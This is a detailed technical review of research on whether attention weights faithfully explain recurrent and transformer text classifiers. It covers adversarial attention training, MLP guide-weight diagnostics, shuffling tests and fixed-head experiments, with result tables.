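|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.514 |
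| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.405 |

All four adversaries classify about as well as the base model. Moving the attention this far added between 0.003 and 0.009 to the TVD.

By the published formula, a TVD of 0.014 is an average change of 1.4 percentage points in the predicted probability. The real change may be twice that. Amini and Kosseim reused Wiegreffe and Pinter's code for these measures, and the TVD that Amini and Kosseim report counts only one of the two class probabilities, so it can't exceed 0.5. If the 2019 figures were computed the same way, they are also half what the formula would give. Halving would not change the shapes of the curves or the comparisons between datasets.

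An average JSD of 0.4 could also mean either that the attention moved moderately in every text or that it moved completely in 58% of them and not at all in the rest.

On SST, raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514, while the TVD stayed at 0.036. The next higher setting gave a JSD of 0.420. Training seems able to settle on either of two kinds of solution, one near the base model's attention and one far from it, partly by chance. Because each setting was run only once and the results are this uneven, small differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

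At the other end of the sweep, SST adversaries kept their predictions even at λ = 1. At that setting, moving all the attention to a word that had 3% of it lowers the loss by 3.5, while ruining the prediction completely adds at most 1. The total loss could therefore have fallen even if the predictions were ruined. This proved unnecessary, and the TVD was 0.039, barely above the floor. The JSD on SST never passed 0.653, probably because the sentences are short. Moving all the attention to a word that had 3% of it gives a JSD of only 0.625.

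### How much did the per-instance search exaggerate?

Wiegreffe and Pinter think their curves partly support Jain and Wallace. They write that the convex shape of most of the curves "does lend support to the claim that attention scores are easily manipulable". But they call the size of the effect in Jain and Wallace's per-instance search "a considerable exaggeration", because the adversarial weights it finds lie well below the curve, diverging more from the original attention for less change in the prediction.

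"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that it is difficult to train an adversary whose attention is far from the original model's and which is consistent on every text. It gives the example of an IMDb review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by Tom and Peter Finch". The original model, the per-instance search and the trained adversary all predict a positive review with a probability above 0.998. The per-instance search puts all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gives several words more than 0.1 each.

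The exaggeration is real, but the graph makes it look bigger than it is. Jain and Wallace's search kept the trained model and rejected any attention weights that changed the prediction by more than 0.01. On IMDb, a newly trained model exceeds that limit even when it isn't trained to attend differently, with a TVD of 0.011. On SST, the TVD of such a model is 0.032, and most of the adversaries are only slightly above that. Much of the vertical gap between the two methods therefore comes from training a second network and has nothing to do with attention.

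The curve also does not show the smallest possible change in predictions for a given change in attention. On SST, the classifier with equal attention weights lies below the curve, even though it was not trained as an adversary. Adversarial training finds some models that attend elsewhere, but not the best ones, and a better optimiser could only lower the curve.

In their later summary for a general audience, Wiegreffe and Pinter say that different weights can be found but are "not necessarily as prevalent as others have claimed". The adversaries are poor evidence about prevalence because they show how far one model's attention can move. Shuffling comes closer to measuring how many weightings would preserve a given prediction, and it suggests that the number is large for many film reviews.

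### How one model can attend elsewhere

A per-instance adversary can only reweight the hidden states the base model already has, whereas a trained adversary can learn new ones. Amini and Kosseim illustrate the difference with the task of classifying "football is life" as being about sport or fruit. Only "football" is informative, but an LSTM can carry that information to the position of "is", so the model can attend to "is" instead.

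They tested this on artificial texts of 50 to 100 words. In the hardest version, one word expressed a sentiment and every other word was "something". They trained adversaries with an LSTM encoder and with a context-free encoder (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, which processes each word separately), using nine random seeds for each. They did the same on the real datasets:

| Dataset | LSTM: F1, base model | LSTM: F1, adversary | LSTM: TVD | MLP: F1, base model | MLP: F1, adversary | MLP: TVD |
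|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One informative word | 0.974 | 0.947 | 0.015 | 0.975 | 0.221 | 0.231 |
| IMDb | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.038 | 0.882 | 0.158 | 0.190 |
| SST | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.034 | 0.816 | 0.605 | 0.173 |
| Diabetes | 0.733 | 0.729 | 0.018 | 0.665 | 0.134 | 0.147 |
| Anemia | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.058 | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.093 |

The LSTM adversaries reached an average JSD of 0.626 on SST and at least 0.691 on the other four, and they still classified nearly as well as their base models. Most of the MLP adversaries lost the task. (The exception is texts in which every word expresses the sentiment, where an MLP adversary can simply pick other words, and its TVD was close to zero.)

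The first row is the most instructive because each of its texts contains a single word of evidence. The LSTM adversary attends to almost entirely different positions from the base model but still gets most of the answers right, so information from that one word must have reached other positions. In such texts, at least one of the two heatmaps must highlight the word "something", which carries no evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter's requirement of a single consistent model rules out arbitrary weights, but it doesn't guarantee that a heatmap highlights the right word. As Tutek and Šnajder note, Pruthi and colleagues showed that models can even learn to put little attention on words they rely on.

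An encoder that moves information would also explain a result in Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight, pooled those with the same rank across texts, and estimated the mutual information between each pool and the model's output, or how much the hidden states reveal about the output. For ordinary LSTM classifiers with additive attention, higher ranks nearly always carried more information. The rank correlation, a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks, averaged 0.92 across their tasks.

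Wen and colleagues repeated this with adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and the correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. The clearest case is AG News, where the adversary's attention had an average JSD of 0.664 from the base model's, nearly the maximum possible, but the correlation fell by only 0.05. So the adversary was still attending to hidden states that were informative in its own network.

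This makes it harder to use the adversary as evidence against the base model's heatmap, because each heatmap can correctly show which positions mattered in its own model. A heatmap can still mislead readers about which words mattered, for example by highlighting "is" in "football is life".

### Where adversaries are hard to find

Wiegreffe and Pinter also drew the curves separately for each class. The curve for the positive Diabetes cases, where they expected adversaries to be hardest to find, stands out as nearly concave. Averages over the whole dataset hide this difference between the classes. The test set has 1,295 negative summaries and only 319 positive ones, so if only the positive cases changed, an overall TVD of 0.015 would mean an average change of 0.076 in those cases.

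Shuffling and the per-instance search had identified the same cases, and the agreement of the three methods is good evidence that this base model relied on its attention there. It is less certain that another model would need those positions. Amini and Kosseim's Diabetes adversaries reached the maximum JSD while F1 fell only from 0.733 to 0.729, which is very unlikely if the positive cases had resisted. They attribute the difference from Wiegreffe and Pinter's result to their base model, whose F1 was 0.042 lower. They also used a different loss and allowed up to 80 epochs (passes through the training data), where Wiegreffe and Pinter had used 40 on this dataset. The resistance of the positive cases may therefore be specific to one base model and one training procedure.

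Too little training data can produce a high TVD even when attention is not the cause. Naim and Asher ran the same adversarial training on 20 Newsgroups, the smallest of the datasets, and compared the adversary's predictions with the base model's. The root-mean-square difference was 0.20, compared with 0.03 on IMDb and 0.01 on AG News, and they attribute the larger difference to the small number of texts. An adversary trained on few examples will imitate the base model poorly on new ones, regardless of where it attends. Someone who looked only at the predictions might wrongly conclude that the original attention was indispensable. Training another model with λ = 0 would show how much of the difference comes from poor imitation.

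Wen and colleagues also tried to extend the method to question answering and natural language inference, but report that it did not produce divergent attention there. This is consistent with the large losses from shuffling in two-text models, where the question affects the output only through the attention weights. The encoder processes the passage without access to the question, so it can't gather the answer at one position in advance, and the attention has to select it.

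Still, a divergent model for question answering should be possible. The encoder could copy each place name in a story to the full stop after it, and the attention could then select the right full stop instead of the right name. Failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists, because the search can be unreliable. In one of Amini and Kosseim's artificial tasks, a quarter of the words in each text were informative. Four of nine MLP adversaries with different random seeds reached almost complete divergence with perfect F1 scores, and the other five failed almost completely.

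### What imitation and divergence leave open

Tutek and Šnajder were initially enthusiastic about the trained adversary and ran it on their own models, but found it hard to draw conclusions from the results. One complaint is that the loss trains the adversary to reproduce the base model's predictions, including its mistakes. They believe this severely limits the search, because a model that has to make the same mistakes will tend to exploit the same patterns in the data and therefore attend to the same words.

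The λ = 0 models are consistent with this. Their loss had no attention term, yet their average JSD from the base model was between 0.043 and 0.098. If they started from the same random weights as the base model, that would explain some of the closeness. Training on the true labels instead would give an adversary more freedom, but it would test whether an equally accurate model can attend elsewhere. Jain and Wallace's argument concerns different weights for the *same* prediction, so a test of it has to hold the predictions fixed. If Tutek and Šnajder are right, the published curves overstate how tightly attention is constrained in accurate classifiers generally.

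In all four datasets, some value of λ produced a model with an average JSD above 0.4 and an F1 score within 0.01 of the base model's. The paper's summary of the experiment, that training seldom produces adversarial weights even when the loss rewards them, is therefore surprising.

Tutek and Šnajder also criticize the use of JSD. Moving attention from "brilliant" to "superb" can produce the same JSD as moving it from "brilliant" to "by", although most people would accept the first as an alternative explanation and the second looks spurious. They argue that nobody can tell from a high JSD which kind of change the adversary has found without knowing which words in the text are relevant. They recommend using datasets in which people have marked those words.

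Such marks would show whether the adversary's heatmaps are plausible, but not whether they are faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* advises against using human judgement to assess faithfulness, since a model may have relied on words that no person would choose. But the complaint does limit what the curves can establish. If a JSD of 0.6 came from moving attention from one word of praise to another, it would mean that the original heatmap was incomplete. If it came from moving attention to prepositions, it would mean that a consistent, accurate model can produce a heatmap that misleads readers about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to separate useful weights from useless ones without human judges, by giving the adversary's weights to a simpler model that can't pass information between words.

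## Frozen attention weights as guides for a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from their LSTM classifiers and imposed them on a network that processes each word in isolation. They reasoned that if the weights pick out informative words, the weights should also help this simpler network. In their talk on the paper, they listed "work well in uncontextualized settings" among the requirements for attention weights to be a faithful explanation.

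### A classifier without context

The simpler network is an MLP with one hidden layer, which turns the embedding of each word w into a vector and then into a single score u(w). The prediction is

ŷ = σ(Σₜ gₜ u(wₜ)),

where wₜ is the word at position t and gₜ is its guide weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed the guide weights for every text in advance and used them in both training and testing, so the MLP could adapt only its word scores.

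The MLP is in effect a list of word scores, and the guide determines how much each one counts in a given text. Every occurrence of a word has the same score, so the prediction depends only on the total weight each distinct word receives, not on word order or on which occurrences receive the weight.

In an LSTM, a large weight on "and" can make sense if the hidden state at that position contains evidence from "brilliant". In the MLP, the same weight multiplies the score of "and" itself, which is the same in every review. Weights from an LSTM should therefore help the MLP only if they fall on words that are informative by themselves.

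Wiegreffe and Pinter compared equal weights, weights the MLP learned with its own scoring network, the base LSTM's weights, and the weights of an LSTM adversary trained with λ = 0.001. The last row of the table gives the F1 score for labelling every text positive, which follows from the class sizes.

| Guide weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
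| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| No model, always positive | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |

### Where the base model's weights help

The base LSTM's weights beat both equal weights and the MLP's own weights on all four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the LSTM's weights "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent".

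The gain over equal weights is very large on Diabetes and very small on SST. Discharge summaries are so long that, with equal weights, the few words that indicate diabetes have almost no influence. The MLP also can't copy the evidence to other positions, as the LSTM trained with equal weights can.

The gain over the MLP's own weights is smaller, between 0.007 and 0.054, and on SST it is within the expected variation between random seeds. It is also harder to interpret. The MLP's scoring network scores each word separately, so the ratio of the weight of "brilliant" to that of "the" is the same in every review that contains both, while the LSTM's weights can change with the context. Unless the LSTM learned better weights for each word, the gain comes from contextual information that reaches the MLP through the LSTM's weights.

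The guided MLP also outperforms the LSTM with equal weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take to suggest that attention matters more on these datasets than the word-level architecture. But getting the guide weights requires running an LSTM. An MLP that learns its own attention weights beats the equal-weight LSTM on Anemia and IMDb and loses to it on Diabetes and SST. The difference is at most 0.021 on each dataset.

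### Where the adversary's weights fail

The adversary's weights are much worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb. On Diabetes they are better than equal weights, but still far worse than the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that adversarial weights are "usually completely incapable" of giving useful guidance, which is too strong for Diabetes.

Some of the Diabetes loss also has another cause, since that adversary was a worse classifier to begin with:

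| Dataset | Base LSTM | MLP with base weights | Adversarial LSTM | MLP with adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.690 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

IMDb is the clearest case. The two LSTMs perform equally well, but only one set of attention weights helps the MLP much.

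On Anemia the adversary's weights work as well as the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, since most of the summaries are positive and positive ones tend to contain a handful of indicative words that an adversary can't easily avoid. The adversary's attention therefore stayed closer to the base model's, with an average JSD of 0.576, compared with 0.615 to 0.646 on the other datasets.

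It is not obvious that this is enough.

A JSD of 0.576 is still 83% of the maximum, and the small increase to IMDb's 0.615 would have to explain the difference between losing nothing and losing 0.205. The explanation may still be right, because an average can hide positive summaries whose attention hardly changed. It could be tested with the adversary that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained on Anemia with λ = 0.002, which has a JSD of 0.666. If closeness to the base model is what matters, that adversary's weights should be a much worse guide.

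The adversary's training also makes its failures on SST and IMDb less surprising. Its loss rewarded attention to words that the base model had ignored, so if the base model favoured informative words, the adversary had to favour uninformative ones. Its poor results confirm that the base model's words were useful, but they reveal little about alternative weights that weren't trained to avoid those words. Weights from the retrained models with other random seeds would have been a fairer comparison, but Wiegreffe and Pinter don't report using them as guides.

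### Useful to the MLP, faithful to the LSTM

Attention weights can accurately describe what one model averaged and still be a poor guide for a simpler network. If an LSTM attends to "is" in Amini and Kosseim's example "football is life", the weight correctly describes what the LSTM averaged. But the MLP has only the word "is", which occurs in texts about both sport and fruit, so the weight doesn't help it tell them apart.

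Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes from the diagnostic that adversarial weights seem to encode less information. They do contain less information that a network without context can use. But Wen and colleagues found that trained adversaries still put most weight on hidden states that were informative in their own networks.

Attention weights can also guide the simpler network well without faithfully explaining the LSTM's prediction. The invented texts A and B have the same weights, but the prediction depends on the weights only in text B. The diagnostic can't detect this difference because it uses the LSTM's weights but discards its hidden states and output layer. For the same reason, it doesn't address Jain and Wallace's finding that many predictions barely depend on the weights.

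In a related test, *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) measured how well a simpler classifier could reproduce the original model's decisions. A linear classifier received the ten most attended words of each IMDb review, without their order. It matched the original recurrent model's decision on 93.1% of reviews, compared with 67.3% for ten random words and 86.3% for words chosen by gradients. This shows that the most attended words are enough to predict the model's decision, but not that they caused it. Treviso and Martins treat success on this test as a measure of plausibility.

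Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer is a good one for people who read heatmaps, though. A heatmap colours words, and its readers, like the MLP, have no access to the hidden states. If the adversary's heatmap highlights "is", it misleads them about the evidence even if it correctly records the LSTM's average. The diagnostic was meant to test whether the two heatmaps are equally good explanations, and in this sense they are not.

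### Weights that carry the label

A more serious problem is that the guides come from a network that has processed the whole text. That network may already have computed the answer, and its attention weights can pass the answer to the simpler network.

Suppose an LSTM puts 0.4 of its attention on "the" and 0.1 on commas in positive reviews, and does the reverse in negative ones. Nearly every review contains both, so their presence doesn't indicate the label. But an MLP that uses these frozen weights could classify the reviews very well from these two uninformative tokens. If it learns a score of 10 for "the" and −10 for the comma, the weighted total is 3 for positive reviews and −3 for negative ones, which gives predictions of 0.953 and 0.047.

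In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) call such codes combinatorial shortcuts and show that they can arise in training. They added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDb review. The attention mechanism could use the whole review to choose its weights, but could put them only on these tokens and the first five words. In a model that only summed the weighted word vectors, "A" received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones. The other three tokens together received 93.4% in negative reviews and 0.3% in positive ones.

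This model ignores word order, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's MLP, so a network can use a code in the attention weights without information about word positions. However, codes are unusually useful in this setting because the first five words of a review seldom reveal its verdict. Bai and colleagues also trained the attention together with the layers that used it, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTM was never trained with the MLP, so nothing in its training encouraged a code for the MLP to use.

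Separate training removes the incentive but not the possibility. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses tests that hide part of an input and retrain a classifier on the rest. If C is the class, M the mask that determines what stays visible, and x′ the masked input, the information available to the classifier is

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

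The first term on the right is the information in the visible features, and the second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask would add if x′ were already known. If the masked input reveals the mask completely, the third term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the score. A retrained network can then do well by learning which masks go with which class.

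*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that trains one network to select important pixels and another to classify images from the selection. The method identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel can't show what a digit looks like, so the selecting network must have recognised the digit and encoded the answer in which pixel it selected.

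The leak seems to be much smaller when the selecting and predicting parts are trained separately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tried to predict models' decisions on IMDb from the pattern of highlighted positions, without the words. They scored 69.1 for a system that trained the two parts together and 54.2 for one that trained them separately, where guessing would score 50. These highlights were all-or-nothing, and graded attention weights could carry more information. Still, an arbitrary code is unlikely to explain most of the guided MLP's 0.905.

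Treviso and Martins provide better evidence against arbitrary codes, because they also tested people. Annotators saw only the five most attended words of a review, in shuffled order, and matched the recurrent model's decision 89.25% of the time. Nobody had taught the annotators a code, so the words must have been informative through their ordinary meanings.

But a network can also convey its decision by choosing which meaningful words to attend to. In the review "critics called it dull, but I thought it was good", an LSTM can use the whole sentence to decide that the review is positive and then put its attention on "good". The MLP then needs only a positive score for "good" to get the right answer, because the LSTM has already interpreted the sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar failure, which they call the dominant selector, in which the selecting network bases its decision on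 one passage and then highlights another that will lead to the same decision.

### Controls that would separate the readings

The adversary already provides a partial control. On IMDb it processed the same texts as the base model and classified them as well, but its weights raised the MLP's F1 only to 0.700. Processing the whole text therefore doesn't automatically put the label into the weights in a form that the MLP can use. This result is probably Wiegreffe and Pinter's best reply to the worry that the weights encode the label, although it can't rule out such a code in the base model's weights.

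Another safeguard is to withhold the weights at test time. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained student models to imitate a teacher's decisions on IMDb and let them use the teacher's explanations only in training. With 2,000 reviews, a BiLSTM student with attention agreed with the teacher on 82.1% of new reviews without explanations and 84.6% with attention-based ones. A deliberate code, which highlighted the first tenth of the text for positive decisions and the next tenth for negative ones, reduced agreement to 72.4%. Attention can therefore convey something useful beyond the answer to the text at hand. (The teacher was BERT, so this doesn't directly vindicate the LSTM's weights.)

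The obvious control for the MLP diagnostic is to train the word scores with weights that carry no information about the label. One could shuffle the base LSTM's weights within each training text, train the MLP on these, freeze it, and use the unshuffled weights only at test time. Jethani and colleagues apply the same principle in EVAL-X, an evaluation method that trains a classifier on randomly masked inputs, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) also adopts it. If the base LSTM's weights still beat equal weights, the highlighted words are informative in their own right. If the advantage disappears, the original MLP had probably learned a code from the weights.

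Random training works less well on long texts because a shuffle seldom puts much weight on any given word. The MLP may therefore never properly learn the score of the one word in a discharge summary that indicates diabetes, so a negative result on Diabetes would be hard to interpret. Sentiment is a better case because many words in a review carry some evidence.

This control also would not detect a network that decides first and then highlights suitable words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this problem with EVAL-X by building explanations using only a model's predicted labels and statistics on which words go with each label. On a dataset of film reviews, ten words chosen this way gave an accuracy of up to 83.7%, high enough to pass as genuine explanations under EVAL-X.

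A simpler control would address that case by averaging the weight the LSTM gives each word across all the training texts and using these averages, rescaled to sum to 1, as the guide. A word's relative weight would then be the same in every text and couldn't depend on the LSTM's prediction. If F1 on IMDb stayed near 0.905, the LSTM's weights would reflect a stable measure of word importance, as Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest. If it fell to about 0.888, the level the MLP reached with its own weights, the gain would have come from context.

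Even then, the gain could be legitimate. In the review that calls a film good after reporting that critics found it dull, "good" is the more important word, and only the context shows this. The weight on "good" both marks the important word and reveals the verdict, so a test based only on words and weights can't show whether the LSTM relied on "good" to make its prediction or highlighted the word afterwards.

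## Repeating the tests on retrained recurrent models and on transformers

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the shuffling test on the same six datasets with nearly the same LSTM, but trained it differently. They suspected that predictions changed little when the attention weights were shuffled because nothing in a classifier's training keeps a hidden state close to its own word. If so, a network whose hidden states stay close to their words should be more sensitive to its attention weights.

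### Keeping hidden states close to their words

One of their changes, tying, adds a penalty to the training loss,

(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − xₜ‖²,

where xₜ is the embedding of word t and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Masked-word training instead hides 15% of the words and makes the network predict them from the hidden states at their positions while it also learns to classify. Concatenation simply attaches each embedding to its hidden state. The table gives F1 scores in percent with additive attention, averaged over five runs, and the points each model lost when they shuffled its weights at test time.

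| Dataset | Ordinary: F1 | Loss | Concatenation: F1 | Loss | Tying: F1 | Loss | Masked-word: F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.7 | 4.7 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.9 | 2.6 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.3 | 28.2 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 88.3 | 14.0 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
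| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 92.8 | 22.2 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

On SST, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 5.0 points for the ordinary model, 18.0 for the tied model and 15.6 for the masked-word model. Without shuffling, tying lowered F1 by only 0.7 points and masked-word training by only 1.4. Diabetes is missing because every change to the weights reduced its F1 to zero, which is consistent with it being the exception earlier. Masked-word training didn't always make the model more sensitive to shuffling. With dot-product attention, a simpler way of scoring hidden states, the masked-word model lost 5.4 points on SST and the ordinary model lost 6.5.

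Tutek and Šnajder also converted each token's score into a probability. In one SST sentence they plot, most words in the ordinary model had nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, as in the invented text A. In the tied model, neutral words stayed close to 0.5. Averaged over all tokens, tying lowered this probability from 0.712 to 0.586 on SST and from 0.887 to 0.615 on AG News. This is good evidence that copying by the encoder caused much of the stability that Jain and Wallace found.

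Tutek and Šnajder attribute the problem to hidden states losing information about their words, but their results suggest that this is only part of the cause. They also tried a residual connection, which adds each embedding to its hidden state, and report that it behaved much like concatenation under shuffling. On SST it preserved more information about frequent words than tying did, with an estimated mutual information of 5.06 against 4.87 (the ordinary model had 2.32). Yet the average token probability barely fell, from 0.712 to 0.685. A hidden state can evidently contain both its own word and the prediction for the whole sentence. Tying works better, presumably because it penalises anything in the hidden state besides the word.

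F1 is a coarse measure of these changes. When Tutek and Šnajder gave the tied IMDb model equal attention weights at test time, its F1 fell to 30.9, less than half what it would get by labeling every review positive, probably because it labeled most of them negative. Once neutral words score close to zero, the average over the whole review does too, and a small bias can then decide the label.

Tutek and Šnajder also trained adversaries, using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method with JSD in place of KL. Moving the attention away from the base model's raised TVD more for the masked-word models than for the ordinary ones, except for one outlier on Diabetes. This agrees with the shuffling results, but they drew few conclusions from it because they had doubts about the trained adversary.

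Shuffling the attention weights did less harm as the encoder got deeper, which is the opposite of the effect of tying. On SST, shuffling lowered the ordinary model's score by 5.0 points with one LSTM layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. On IMDb, the drops were 13.4, 3.8 and 1.4 points. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary, but the trend is what one would expect if every extra layer spreads the evidence further. It also suggests that a single attention layer on top of a very deep encoder would explain the model's predictions poorly.

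### Adding a score for the word itself

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tried another remedy on five encoders, including BERT with an attention layer on top. They multiplied each weighted hidden state by a learned score r(wₜ) that depends only on the word, so that

c = Σₜ αₜ r(wₜ) hₜ.

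They then deleted an explanation's top-ranked word from the text itself and reran the whole model. This is closer to the leave-one-out test than to shuffling, and it measures the importance of words instead of positions.

Adding r had mixed results. With additive attention and the simplest form of r, deleting the most attended word changed 7.3% of decisions, compared with 8.4% in models without r. When words were ranked by the attention weight times its gradient, deleting the top word changed 14.0% of decisions with r and 11.7% without it. The two rankings differ because, in a binary classifier with r, position t contributes αₜ r(wₜ) sₜ to the total, so the gradient with respect to αₜ includes r(wₜ), while the weight alone does not. Adding r therefore improved the explanation that combined attention with gradients, but made an ordinary heatmap of the attention weights a slightly worse explanation.

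### Do the attended positions hold the information?

Wen and colleagues measured how closely attention tracks the information in the hidden states, instead of changing the weights. They found a rank correlation of 0.92 for the BiLSTM with additive attention, but the correlation varied by design. Averaged over all datasets and encoders, it was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention.

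To find out which part of the model was responsible, Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states and trained a new attention mechanism on them. The correlation stayed the same or rose slightly on every dataset. When they instead fixed the attention weights and retrained everything else, it fell on every dataset, by 0.16 on IMDb, 0.75 on AG News and 1.32 on 20 Newsgroups. So the attention mechanism learns to find informative positions, and the encoder doesn't reliably move information to the positions with the most weight. This counts against the idea that trained weights are arbitrary. But the new attention mechanism in the frozen-encoder experiment wasn't rewarded for attending to different positions, so the experiment leaves open whether the same hidden states would support a very different set of weights.

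The correlation had also persisted after adversarial training, but some of Wen and colleagues' adversaries were weak. On SST, the average JSD from the base model was only 0.316, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter had reached 0.514 with the same λ. On the tweets about drug reactions, Wen and colleagues' average was 0.194. We would expect attention that has barely changed to stay informative. The AG News adversary is much better evidence because its attention diverged almost completely from the base model's.

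Wen and colleagues conclude that attention can serve as a proxy for explanation in classification, but acknowledge that they connected the output only to the hidden states and not to the input words. Their rank correlation also depends only on the order of the pools, not on how far apart they are. If every position carried almost the same information, as in text A, tiny differences could still produce a correlation near 1, even though shuffling would hardly change the predictions.

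### Shuffling inside a transformer

A transformer has many sets of attention weights, because each layer has several heads and each head computes a separate attention distribution for every position in the text. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a review of 179 tokens produces 25,776 distributions. Changing the weights in one layer also changes the hidden states passed to the next layer, which then computes different weights. An experimenter can therefore no longer hold the hidden states fixed, and the altered states may be unlike those the later layers were trained on.

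Vashishth and colleagues ran the most direct counterpart of the permutation test in 2019. They shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of a translation transformer and of BERT models they had fine-tuned for classification, without retraining. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including sentiment classification, where their recurrent models had lost only a few points. In translation, most of the drop came from shuffling the first decoder layer or the attention connecting the decoder to the source sentence.

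They attribute the contrast to their argument that attention over a single text in a recurrent classifier is only a gate. A simpler explanation is that BERT uses attention to build its hidden states, so shuffling the attention weights changes those states, which Jain and Wallace's tests had left unchanged. The two results are compatible, and the BERT result doesn't show that any particular heatmap explains a prediction.

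### Replacing attention with constants

Later studies replaced a head's weights with their average over many texts. This resembles imposing equal weights on a trained classifier, but it is a smaller change because the averaged weights still favor the positions that the head usually weights most. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this to three pretrained transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They froze the pretrained parameters and trained a small classifier on top. Replacing the weights in every head lowered performance on six tasks by a relative average of 8%, and replacing them in half of the heads usually made little difference. Models with better original scores lost more.

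The 8% average understates the loss. In the base version of RoBERTa, sentiment accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.87, a relative drop of about 4%, but the error rate rose from 9% to 13%. On a task that involved judging whether sentences are grammatical, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.31. But a version in which each token attended only to itself had a sentiment accuracy of 0.80, so much of attention's contribution to sentiment classification came from mixing the words in a fixed pattern that did not depend on the text.

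Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) applied this test to current language models in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* They ranked the heads by how much their attention varied between texts and replaced the least variable ones with averages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. In a model with 124 million parameters, fixing a quarter of the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised the final perplexity by about 0.7%. Doing the same after training raised it by 8.2%. In a model with a billion parameters, fixing a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised it by 0.5%.

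A gap like the one between 0.7% and 8.2% also appeared in the recurrent IMDb classifiers, where imposing equal attention weights at test time did far more harm than training with them. In both cases, the trained model depended on attention that a model trained differently largely did not need.

Li and colleagues also replaced heads in the existing language model Qwen3-4B, without further training. Fixing 10% of the heads lowered mean accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 points, fixing 20% by 1.79 and fixing 30% by 4.79. At 30%, sentiment accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.4%, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 84.5% to 73.1%. The loss depended heavily on which heads were fixed. When 10% were chosen by a different measure of variability, the mean loss was 3.27 points instead of 0.37.

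These results are a fairly clear warning about some transformer heatmaps. If a head can use the same pattern for every text with little loss in performance, its weights can't be why the model treated one text differently from another. The warning doesn't extend to the remaining heads, because Li and colleagues deliberately picked the heads whose patterns varied least.

### Training with random attention

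The transformer counterpart of the uniform baseline is a model that never learns where to attend. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch. One version mixes positions with a random matrix that stays the same for every text. Another freezes the query and key matrices, which score how well two positions match, at random values, so its attention still depends on the text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

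| Task | Ordinary transformer | Random queries and keys | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (sentiment) | 90.55 | 90.86 | 92.56 |
| Balanced parentheses | 95.80 | 97.38 | 96.17 |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Looking up a value by its key | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |

Fixed mixing did not harm sentiment classification but ruined the lookup task. The recurrent models had shown the same difference between reviews and question answering, presumably for the same reason, since a fixed pattern can't select a position to suit the question. Fixed mixing also worsened language modelling, raising perplexity on a collection of educational web pages from about 21 to 59, while the version with random queries and keys reached about 24.

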